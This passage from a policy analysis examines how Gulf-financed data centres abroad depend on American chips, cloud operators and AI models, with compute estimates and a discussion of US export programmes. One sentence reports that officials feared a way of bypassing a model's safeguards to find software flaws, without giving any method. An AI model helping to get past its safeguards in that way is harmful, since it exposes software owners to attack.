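A data centre that Gulf investors finance in a third country depends on many outsiders besides the investors. The quickest ways to disable one from abroad would be to withdraw its cloud software or its AI models, which are mostly American. A ban on new chips would take years to have much effect. No one is known to have cut off a Gulf-financed site in these ways. Almost none of these sites are running yet, so the evidence comes from other data centres and from one American order in June 2026.

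The table takes the layers in turn. The times are estimates based on how each layer works.

| Layer | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips and repairs | US Commerce Department, chip suppliers | Months for repairs, years for capacity | Stock spare machines, buy Chinese chips |
| Cloud software and operation | The operator or its home government | Hours to days | Keep local copies, agree a handover period |
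| AI models | The developer or its home government | Hours | Keep another model ready |
| Money | The financier | At once during construction, years later afterwards | Secure the funds before building starts |
| Electricity | The host itself | Hours or days, once generators run out of fuel | This is the host's own lever |
| Cables | Cable owners, neighbouring states | At once | Pay for a second route |

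### Chips and repairs

Chips give Washington its widest control over foreign data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips it could identify. Chip manufacturing is concentrated too. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of advanced GPUs.

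A ban on new sales would leave installed chips running. If an assumed 5 per cent of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, a site would still have 77 per cent of its chips working after five years. By then, the chips' age would probably matter more than the failures, since each new generation does far more work than the last.

A host could turn to Huawei, but the same work would take about twice the electricity, a serious problem in a country as short of power as Kenya. Kenya's freedom to import chips without a licence could also end as abruptly as Indonesia's did.

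### Who runs the site

An operator can do harm much sooner, because it controls the software and decides who can log in. To measure how often a foreign government has legal authority over that operator, Richardson and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in 2024. They asked it the same question about "sovereign compute" projects for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. They found projects in 123 countries worth $360 billion in total, including some that were only planned.

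The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They used investment size as a substitute for computing power, which few projects had published.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
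| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Among projects with a known operator, the American share of value is 75 per cent. If every unidentified operator were also American, the share across all projects would be 84 per cent.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that American law might reach 76 per cent of the world's computing. They take an industry estimate that 54 per cent of it is in the United States and add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The total is only a rough guide, because it mixes a measure of capacity with a measure of investment and the data end before the largest Gulf deals.

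The legal basis for that reach is the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they work. Washington could use it to make an American operator in Nairobi keep customer records, hand over data or stop serving a particular customer, but it would not get possession of the building or the machines. Kenya has authority over whatever stands on its territory, so its courts could order the same company to do the opposite. The researchers expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host governments.

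For Gulf-financed sites, the operator can matter more than the owner. Microsoft was to help run the planned Olkaria site in Kenya, which would have exposed the site to American orders despite its Emirati money. Alem.Cloud is not exposed in this way because a Kazakh state company runs it. If G42 becomes an American company to keep its chip exemption after April 2027, Washington could gain authority over any data centre that G42 runs in a third country.

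### June 2026: Washington withdraws two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

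Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Selected companies and government agencies got Mythos back two weeks later (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The Commerce Department dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

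The legal basis was weak. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and that officials had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A customer sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. The legal doubts did not help users in the meantime, because Anthropic complied before it objected.

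A hospital in Nairobi that relied on Fable would have lost access to it that evening, whether its requests ran in Virginia, in Abu Dhabi or in a Gulf-owned data centre in Kenya.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) presents the reversal as a sign that such a ban is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. That is a fair point about a worldwide ban like this one, which also cut off American customers. But an order against a single country would do Americans little harm and might last much longer. Washington also got extra safeguards before it reversed the ban.

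The alternatives came under pressure too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and officials did not approve a wider release until July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licences. The administration has not published its framework for new models. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

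A host's best protection is an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The open-weight model may be weaker than the one it replaces, but that might hardly matter for routine questions to a tax office.

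### Money, electricity and cables

A Gulf financier has the most power before a site opens, because it can stop paying and leave the host with an unfinished building. Once the site is running, the financier has spent its money and would lose rent by closing it. Its power returns when the machines wear out and the host needs money to replace them. In the rough estimate for a 100 MW site in Kenya, the machines cost $1.3 billion and have to pay for themselves within five years, so the host might soon need that much again.

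The host can cut the electricity, but if its own ministries are the main users, it would shut down its own services. A threat to do so is more credible against a site that mostly serves foreigners, such as the one Firebird plans at Ekibastuz. Even there, the host would lose income and deter other investors.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists telecom links, software updates and remote cloud controls among the ways outsiders could apply pressure. A Kenyan ministry could still reach a data centre in Kenya after an undersea cable failed, as long as the log-in system also ran there.

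### Are Gulf companies a new chokepoint?

Ammoun argues that hosting more of the world's computing will give the Gulf states a new form of leverage, which they could use in climate talks to slow the move away from fossil fuels. His argument concerns machines in the Gulf, but sites that Gulf companies finance elsewhere would give them power over particular host countries.

Oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East are a precedent for that kind of power. They gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land in the region. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that states which buy "sovereign" AI from private companies could become dependent in a similar way, because the seller decides what sovereignty means. They acknowledge an important difference, that oil companies took a resource out of the host country while AI companies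 bring one in.

The parallel would be much closer if Gulf computing contracts were exclusive, but none is known to be. MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 expands footprint with $1 billion Vietnam data center plan* mentions no exclusive terms, and the plan's purchase commitments would not by themselves stop a customer from using other suppliers. No binding contract for Olkaria is public. The closest known thing to a priority term is Kenya's undertaking to consider Emirati cloud services until the site opened, which committed it to very little. The contracts are secret, so stricter terms may exist.

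Gulf companies also have too little market share to create a worldwide chokepoint. In the 2024 data, operators from countries other than the United States, China and the host, a group that would include any Gulf company running a site abroad, ran 12 per cent of projects, but their share of the value rounds to zero. The group's share has probably grown since, but G42 still needs American chips, and a host in a dispute with G42 can approach American or Chinese suppliers.

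### G42's digital embassies

In January 2026 G42 offered foreign governments a way to use its computing without a data centre at home. Under its Digital Embassies framework, two governments agree that the guest state's law will apply to the data and systems it keeps on machines abroad. G42 says its cloud unit Core42 will enforce that law through controls called Greenshield, which cover who can log in, how data is handled and what auditors can check. Microsoft supports the scheme, and the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could supply computing for it.

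Estonia and Monaco already keep state data in Luxembourg on similar terms. The Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, does not cover these sites, so each pair of states has to write its own treaty. Saudi Arabia had drafted but not enacted a law on data embassies by January, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). India and the UAE agreed that month to explore the idea, according to New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026).

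The word "embassy" overstates the control a guest state would have. A state's own diplomats decide who enters an ordinary embassy, but here Core42 would run the machines. The Tony Blair Institute advises guest states to keep their own encryption keys, which would stop outsiders from reading stored data. But the keys would not keep a service running if Core42 switched it off or drones hit the building, as they hit Amazon's in March. Microsoft's part could also fall under American orders, and a treaty between the UAE and, say, Kenya could not prevent that.

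As part of its promises to Washington, G42 is piloting a common operating picture that includes cryptographic records of every workload, according to the UAE Embassy. If the system covered a guest state's work, American officials might learn when and how heavily that state used the machines, even if they could not read its files.

In May, the World Economic Forum published a model framework for such agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery, it includes the right to move data and systems elsewhere. That right is most useful to a state that has already tested moving them.

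### A third supplier, or another party who can say no

The case for Gulf money is that it gives host countries an alternative to buying computing from American and Chinese companies. Vietnam also has some bargaining power of its own because, according to EnterpriseAM, new laws require companies to store citizens' sensitive personal data in the country. That gives G42 a reason to build there instead of serving Vietnam from Abu Dhabi.

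Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat reliance on foreigners as a trade-off. A country chooses a level of openness, O, between 0 and 1. The benefit is g ln(1 + kO), which rises more slowly as openness grows, and the risk is pO, which rises steadily. If α is the weight a country puts on control and λ is its sensitivity to risk, setting the extra benefit equal to the extra risk gives the best level:

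O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

If α is 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λp is 0.6, the best level of reliance on foreigners is about 0.58. If the June withdrawal raised λp to 0.8, the best level would fall to about 0.38. The country should then rely on foreigners less, but not try to do everything itself.

The model has a single number for openness, so it treats a country with three independent suppliers the same as a country with one. Yet that number of suppliers determines whether Gulf money makes a host safer. The following example assumes that each party a service depends on has a 2 per cent chance of withdrawing it in any year.

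| Arrangement | Who could stop it | Chance of losing all service in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One American cloud company | The company, the US government | 4.0% |
| A Gulf site that uses the American company's cloud | Those two, the Gulf operator, its government | 7.8% |
| The American cloud and a separate Gulf site with its own software | The US government could stop both; otherwise both must fail | 2.1% |

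The Gulf site nearly doubles the risk of being cut off if it runs on the American service, but nearly halves it if it runs separately. Olkaria was to host Microsoft's cloud, so it would have added parties able to cut off access without adding an independent supplier. The 2.1 per cent figure may be too high, because chips already installed would keep working after Washington stopped selling new ones.

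### Kenya under three arrangements

Suppose the Kenyan government needs as much computing as Alem.Cloud's 496 H200s provide, which is equivalent to about 250 Blackwells. It could rent from an American cloud region in Nairobi, like the one Oracle is preparing. It could rent part of a 100 MW site at Olkaria that G42 finances and runs with Microsoft. Or it could buy its own machine and run an open-weight model on it.

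The costs are based on earlier estimates of $7.32 an hour for an H100, $630 million a year for the full Olkaria site, and $50 million for a machine that lasts five years.

| | American cloud | Gulf-financed site | Own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About $32 million at retail prices | About $4.5 million, if others rent the rest | About $11 million, plus staff |
| Washington bans chip sales to Kenya | Keeps running, may not grow | Keeps running, cannot grow | Keeps running, cannot replace failed chips |
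| Washington orders American companies to stop serving the government | Stops within days | Cloud stops; G42 might restart the chips with other software | Keeps running |
| An American developer withdraws its model | Needs another model | Needs another model | No effect |
| The Gulf financier pulls out | No effect | No new machines, possible closure | No effect |
| The machines break down | Company moves the work elsewhere | Microsoft may be able to move the work | Stops until Kenyan staff repair it |

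The Gulf-financed site is the cheapest only if it attracts other tenants. If Kenya had to guarantee payment for half of the site, the bill would be about $315 million a year.

A machine of its own would give Kenya the most protection against foreign governments and companies, but the least against ordinary breakdowns. The government could run its essential tax and identity systems on that machine, keep a backup elsewhere, and rent the rest of its computing from whoever offers the best terms. The machine would cost $11 million a year before staff and backup, about 0.03 per cent of the state budget, and finding engineers to run it might be harder than paying for it.

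## Late 2026: how much AI capability has spread

None of the data centres that Gulf companies have helped build in host countries could train a frontier model today. The only one running, Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud, is large enough to adapt other developers' published models and run them for perhaps a million people.

A country with AI capability may be able to train a frontier model, run one for millions of users, adapt an open-weight model to local needs, or only buy access to a model that runs elsewhere. Buying access requires no chips in the country, so Gulf money adds to a host country's capability only if it lets that country do one of the other three.

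### How long a training run would take

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said some of those models had advanced the frontier and some had used far less. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Another poster there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. His figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5 is a guess.

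So 10²⁶ is a fair size for a frontier run, though possibly low for the very best model. The time it takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency)

An H200 scores about 15,800 under the American export rules. Dividing that by 16, the length in bits of the numbers it works on, gives about 990 trillion operations a second. The GB300, the Blackwell model that G42 and Humain have licences for, does about 2,500 trillion. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so we assume they reach 40 per cent of those speeds.

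- Alem.Cloud: 10²⁶ ÷ (496 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 5.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years.
- A site with 35,000 Blackwells: 10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 33 days.

If a Blackwell did only twice the work of an H200, the second figure would be about six weeks. The table repeats the calculation for other machines and run sizes. The smallest run in the table uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers' models begin.

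| Machines | Status | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud, 496 H200s | Running | 1.6 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Alem.Cloud and Kazakhtelecom's machines, 1,376 chips | Installed | 5 months | 3.8 years | 11 years |
| 100 MW site, 35,000 Blackwells | None in a host country | 3 days | 33 days | 3 months |
| Firebird's licence for Ekibastuz, 45,000 Blackwells | No chips running | 3 days | 26 days | 11 weeks |

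The second row is an optimistic estimate because it treats separate clusters of different chips as one machine. Even on that assumption, most of Kazakhstan's chips would wear out before it finished a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The second row covers the computing that already exists in host countries, and the third covers the computing that investors have promised them.

### How many people the machines could serve

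Running a finished model takes far less computing. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens a chip can produce each second limits how many people it can serve. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The host runs a large open-weight model. An H200 writes 1,000 tokens a second, shared among all the users it is serving at that moment, and a Blackwell writes 2,500.
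- Demand falls at night, so the chips produce half of their maximum over a day.
- Someone who chats with the model gets ten replies a day of 2,000 tokens each, including the reasoning that the user doesn't see.
- Someone who hands work to AI agents uses 2 million tokens a day.

| | Tokens a day | Chat users | Agent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud | 21 billion | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| 100 MW site, 35,000 Blackwells | 3.8 trillion | 190 million | 1.9 million |

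Alem.Cloud could provide a chatbot to about one in twenty Kazakhs if its operator used it for nothing else. The 100 MW site could provide one to three times Kenya's population. Such a site costs roughly $630 million a year, or about $3.30 per chat user but about $330 per agent user.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A model that needs four times as much computing would serve a quarter as many people. Chip speed also understates how much better new hardware is at this work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the Blackwell site may do better than the table suggests. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that token use is growing much faster than the capacity to supply tokens. If most office workers in a country came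 to rely on agents, a site that looks enormous for chat would be modest for their needs.

The host could not run a frontier model with chips alone, because the leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models. One of them would have to agree to install its model at the site, as Microsoft might have arranged at Olkaria. A state that runs its own machine, as Kazakhstan does, can count only on open-weight models.

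Serving foreign customers is harder still. Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries in the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because everyone buys the same hardware at world prices. Small costs from weak data law, unstable regulation or expensive finance can therefore cancel the advantage of cheap power. This is a risk for Ekibastuz, whose main attraction is cheap electricity, and it is consistent with the dispute over guarantees at Olkaria.

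### The share of the world's computing

Epoch AI compares sites by converting their chips into the equivalent number of H100s. By that measure, Alem.Cloud is tiny, and even a full 100 MW site would be much smaller than the largest.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud | about 500 | 0.04% |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, China | 81,000 | 7% |
| 100 MW site, 35,000 Blackwells | about 87,500 | 8% |
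| Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 1.2 million | 100% |

The Horinger figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The size of Colossus 2 follows from that figure and the estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. A 100 MW site full of American chips would thus match a major Huawei installation that draws 170 MW.

Colossus 2 was the largest operating site by power in September 2026, at about 946 MW for the computers alone. By 6 November a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch says about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of these two sites could be wrong. The 35,000 Blackwells would draw 73 MW, or 7 to 8 per cent of either site's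 power.

The same 100 MW site would have been about the largest in the world in August 2024, when the record was 80,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. A host country that opened such a site next year would have roughly the hardware a leading developer had three years earlier.

World capacity had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 100 MW site would have been 0.6 per cent of that, and Alem.Cloud 0.003 per cent. If the total has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 100 MW site's share is now below 0.3 per cent.

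Computing also remains concentrated in the United States. By Epoch's count, the country has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, including those in the Gulf. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Gulf-financed sites abroad would have to grow a great deal to change these totals noticeably.

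### What chips do not supply

A developer needs much more than the 33 days of computing that a final run would take. It first tests ideas in small experiments to reduce the risk of wasting the large run, as a researcher at Anthropic describes in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. If the experiments and failed attempts use four times as many operations as the final run, the whole process would occupy the 35,000 Blackwells for about five and a half months, during which they could serve no users. Training and paying customers compete for the same chips even at the largest companies, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives as a reason OpenAI did not make GPT-5 much bigger.

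Choosing which experiments to run also takes expertise. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of recent progress, and larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. Developers keep many of their best methods and much of their data secret, so a newcomer would train a worse model on the same chips.

Skilled people are scarce in the Gulf and harder to attract during a war. Just Security cites an estimate that the UAE educated only about 15 per cent of its AI workforce, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Emirati developers therefore rely on immigrants, who can leave. The same article finds that most new Gulf deals apply existing AI. Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses, for example, and G42 with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. Before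 the war started, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models.

Most host countries start with less AI capability. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there, and warn that neither gives a government control by itself. Vietnam hosts four positions in the AI supply chain, such as chip packaging, while its own companies hold one. Ekibastuz could follow the same pattern. If Firebird's foreign customers trained a model there, the chips would be in Kazakhstan, but the model and the staff who knew how to make it would be elsewhere.

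### Models from the Gulf and the host countries

The UAE has trained its own models, but it did some of its most ambitious work on rented machines or machines in other countries. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, rented from Amazon's cloud. The model has 180 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-sixth of 10²⁶. Alem.Cloud could repeat the run in about seven months, and 35,000 Blackwell chips could do it in a little over a day.

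G42 trained Jais, an Arabic and English model from the same year, on a Cerebras machine in California. G42 was also using its US machines for the Swahili model it promised Kenya in 2024.

Other projects adapted models that someone else had built. G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university based K2 Think, which they released in 2025, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Saudi state's data authority built several of its first ALLaM models on Meta's Llama 2. Researchers at Kazakhstan's Nazarbayev University adapted Llama 3.1 to make KazLLM, which works in Kazakh. They released it in December 2024, seven months before the country's Alem.Cloud supercomputer opened.

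Alem.Cloud does make such work easier to repeat. Training an open model with 70 billion parameters on a further 100 billion tokens of Kazakh text would take 4.2 × 10²² operations by the same rule, or about two and a half days on the whole machine. Gathering that much good Kazakh text would take far longer. The ability to adapt open models is the most substantial new capability that a host country has gained from any Gulf-assisted machine, and Kazakhstan itself paid for Alem.Cloud.

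According to the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no developer in Kenya, France or Canada had used 10²⁶ operations to train a model by 30 July 2026. McCandlish's statement makes this threshold a weaker test, since most of this year's Claude models would fail it too. A small training run no longer shows that a developer is behind, and the quality of its models is a better guide.

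### The French campus

MGX's investment near Paris is the clearest case of Gulf money going to a company that already knows how to train large models. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund, Mistral, Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance announced plans for a 1.4 GW campus, with the first part running by 2028. MGX has since increased its commitment, according to Just Security, and Mistral is to be the main customer.

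At 35,000 Blackwells per 100 MW, the full campus could hold about 490,000, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days. Mistral might get only part of that capacity, which is planned for the end of the decade. But Mistral has researchers, data and customers, and has trained models from scratch since 2023, so more chips would remove one of the main limits on what it can do next. In Kenya, by contrast, the chips would have arrived before any local developer was ready to use them.

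If Gulf money helps create a frontier developer outside the United States and China, that developer is more likely to be in France than in Africa or Central Asia. France's Mistral would still have to compete with companies that have much more computing power. According to Just Security, the investment is a sign that Abu Dhabi wants technology from outside the two dominant countries, which would give it a reason to keep investing even if the returns were poor.

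### Could better algorithms make small sites matter?

The case for taking small computing clusters seriously has become stronger. backslashN argues that if frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous, or may already be. McCandlish expects algorithms to keep improving, perhaps faster as AI does more of the research, but still calls computing an important foundation.

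Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a training run that takes 16 years on Alem.Cloud with today's methods would take 16 ÷ 6ᵗ years if Kazakhstan waited t years before starting. The total time is shortest if it waits a little under two years and then trains for about seven months. Kazakhstan could then match a model of today's 10²⁶ class in the spring of 2029, on a machine with fewer than 500 chips.

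That date is probably too early. Kazakh researchers would need to know the new methods, which the leading companies don't publish. Many improvements also help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so a small machine would gain less than the sixfold average. If it gained only threefold a year, the finish date would slip to the middle of 2030.

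Governments can also get the same capability much faster by downloading an open-weight model. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The lag in other skills may be longer or shorter. But a government that wants a model as good as today's best would be foolish to spend more than two years training it if it could get an open equivalent in one year.

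Open-weight models make a machine like Alem.Cloud more useful than its place in the rankings suggests. Eight H200s together have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. Alem.Cloud has 62 groups of eight, so it could run dozens of copies at once. A ministry could also rent eight H200s from a commercial cloud, without a Gulf partner or a national supercomputer. Chinese developers who publish their weights have probably done more to spread AI capability to Kazakhstan and Kenya than Gulf investors have.

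The objection applies most to the large, unfinished sites. If training becomes six times more efficient by the end of 2027, 35,000 Blackwells could then match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models in under six days of training, and could repeat the run many times to correct mistakes. That would make a 100 MW site useful to a small team that could not get everything right the first time. Firebird's customers will decide whether to use the chips at Ekibastuz to train models or to run them.

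## Late 2026: does this speed up, widen or steady the AI race?

Gulf-financed computing in host countries has had almost no effect on the AI race so far, because almost none of it is running. Gulf investors have probably sped the race up by buying shares in American developers and financing data centres in the Gulf and the United States. People who follow the deals disagree about whether more of them would extend the American lead, weaken American control or give middle powers a say in how AI develops.

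### The case for exporting American technology

American officials want other countries to build their AI on American chips, models and standards before Chinese companies can supply them. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for trade, said that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). David Fogel, another department official, called the contest with China "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

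The argument depends on how hard it is to change suppliers. A tax office that has moved its records to one company's cloud and trained its staff on that company's software will be reluctant to switch, so whoever sells first tends to keep the customer. Just Security's *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) accepts this reasoning and cites 5G phone networks as a warning of how widely Chinese infrastructure could spread.

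Soliman calls the Gulf's appetite for large, fast projects an "external accelerator" for American AI, since under the plan Gulf states would supply capital and electricity while the United States supplied the chips and cloud software. He also warns that the Gulf states could pursue their ambitions without Washington by turning to Beijing, though this would take longer. That option would give them bargaining power only if Chinese suppliers had enough chips to sell.

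The export argument, however, is mainly about who supplies the world's AI, and only indirectly about who builds the strongest models. If a Kenyan ministry rents an American model, the developer earns some revenue and China loses a customer, but the next model doesn't improve much as a result.

### The American AI exports programme

The main American tool for winning these customers is a Commerce Department programme that Trump ordered in July 2025. Consortia of companies offer packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, which American diplomats promote to foreign buyers. The programme has officially been called the American SI Exports Program since an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

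Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, about three times as many as officials had expected. On 16 November the department chose 33 of them, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The winners get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. A second track, for companies that want help with a single deal and don't offer the full package, opened for applications on 30 November. No public record shows a Gulf-financed data centre in a host country winning support from the programme.

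Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) sets out the rules for the first track:

- The lead company must have its headquarters and its ultimate parent in the United States.
- A package qualifies easily if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States.
- Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company that supplies or adapts the model.
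- No Chinese company can be a member, subcontractor or local partner, and the package cannot include a Chinese open-weight model.

These rules leave some room for Gulf money. G42 could join an American-led consortium as a financier or local partner, but it could not lead one. It also could not supply its own model for a Kenyan package, because the department exempts foreign companies from the American ownership rule only in packages for their home countries.

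Just Security's main criticism is that the programme may take credit for sales that American companies would have made anyway. The first project marketed under it was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys American technology. The article proposes a test of additionality to determine whether federal support changes the outcome. CNAS (2025) had likewise urged the government to spend public money only on exports that private companies would not otherwise deliver.

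Additionality has a drawback, because the deals that need the most help are often the ones without enough customers. At Olkaria, for example, American loan guarantees might have moved some of the risk away from Kenyan taxpayers, but they would not have created demand for renting the machines.

The programme could also put off the governments it is meant to attract. Many of them want American technology without appearing to depend on Washington, and a package with a federal label makes that harder. France spent years arguing about whether to keep national health data on Microsoft's cloud, then moved it to a French supplier. An Emirati partner might make American technology easier for some governments to accept, although the American government could still order the cloud company to stop serving those governments.

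### Pax Silica and the deal with Qatar

Pax Silica is a group of countries, led by the US State Department, that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. The UAE joined in January 2026. Washington announced an expansion in June (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*).

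Joining Pax Silica did not by itself give the UAE freer access to chips. G42 still needed licences for six months after the UAE joined, until the Commerce Department changed its rules in July. Membership matters more as a sign of which side the UAE has chosen, and Pax Silica gives American officials another place to press for common rules on suppliers.

Chip deals matter more, and Washington is still making them one country at a time. On 23 November 2026 it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the state-backed AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The deal sets conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

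Qatar's deal resembles the one the UAE reportedly negotiated in 2025, under which American companies were to get four-fifths of the chips. Qatar's deal has no terms on chips for Qai's planned sites abroad. If Qai builds in a third country, the rules for exporting chips to that country will apply, as they do for G42.

### What China has delivered

Soliman says China's rival system is gaining ground through the sheer number of its chips. Just Security says China has too few chips to offer full packages as advanced as America's, so it combines the chips it can export with other infrastructure and state support. The public record of deliveries fits Just Security's account better.

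China mostly supplies host countries with ordinary data centres and cloud services. Under a 2019 agreement, Huawei built Kenya a national data centre at Konza, outside Nairobi. Public bodies use the centre, which is not known to hold many AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on 3,000 Huawei chips, but her ministry withdrew the statement almost at once. The survey by Richardson and colleagues found almost no AI investment in projects with a Chinese operator.

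Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's users are not typical, since large companies often buy directly from a developer, but the change is too big to dismiss.

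This weakens the claim that American chips shut out Chinese suppliers. A ministry in Astana can rent Nvidia chips on Alem.Cloud and run a Chinese model on them without asking permission. The exports programme forbids that combination in its own packages, but the rule doesn't apply to a host that buys only the chips. American hardware sales can therefore help Chinese developers win users.

### Has Washington given away control?

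Just Security makes the strongest case against the Gulf deals in its article on the July rule for the UAE. It argues that control over computing may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave much of it up for little in return. With less oversight, American officials would also find it harder to protect the weights of American models stored in the Gulf.

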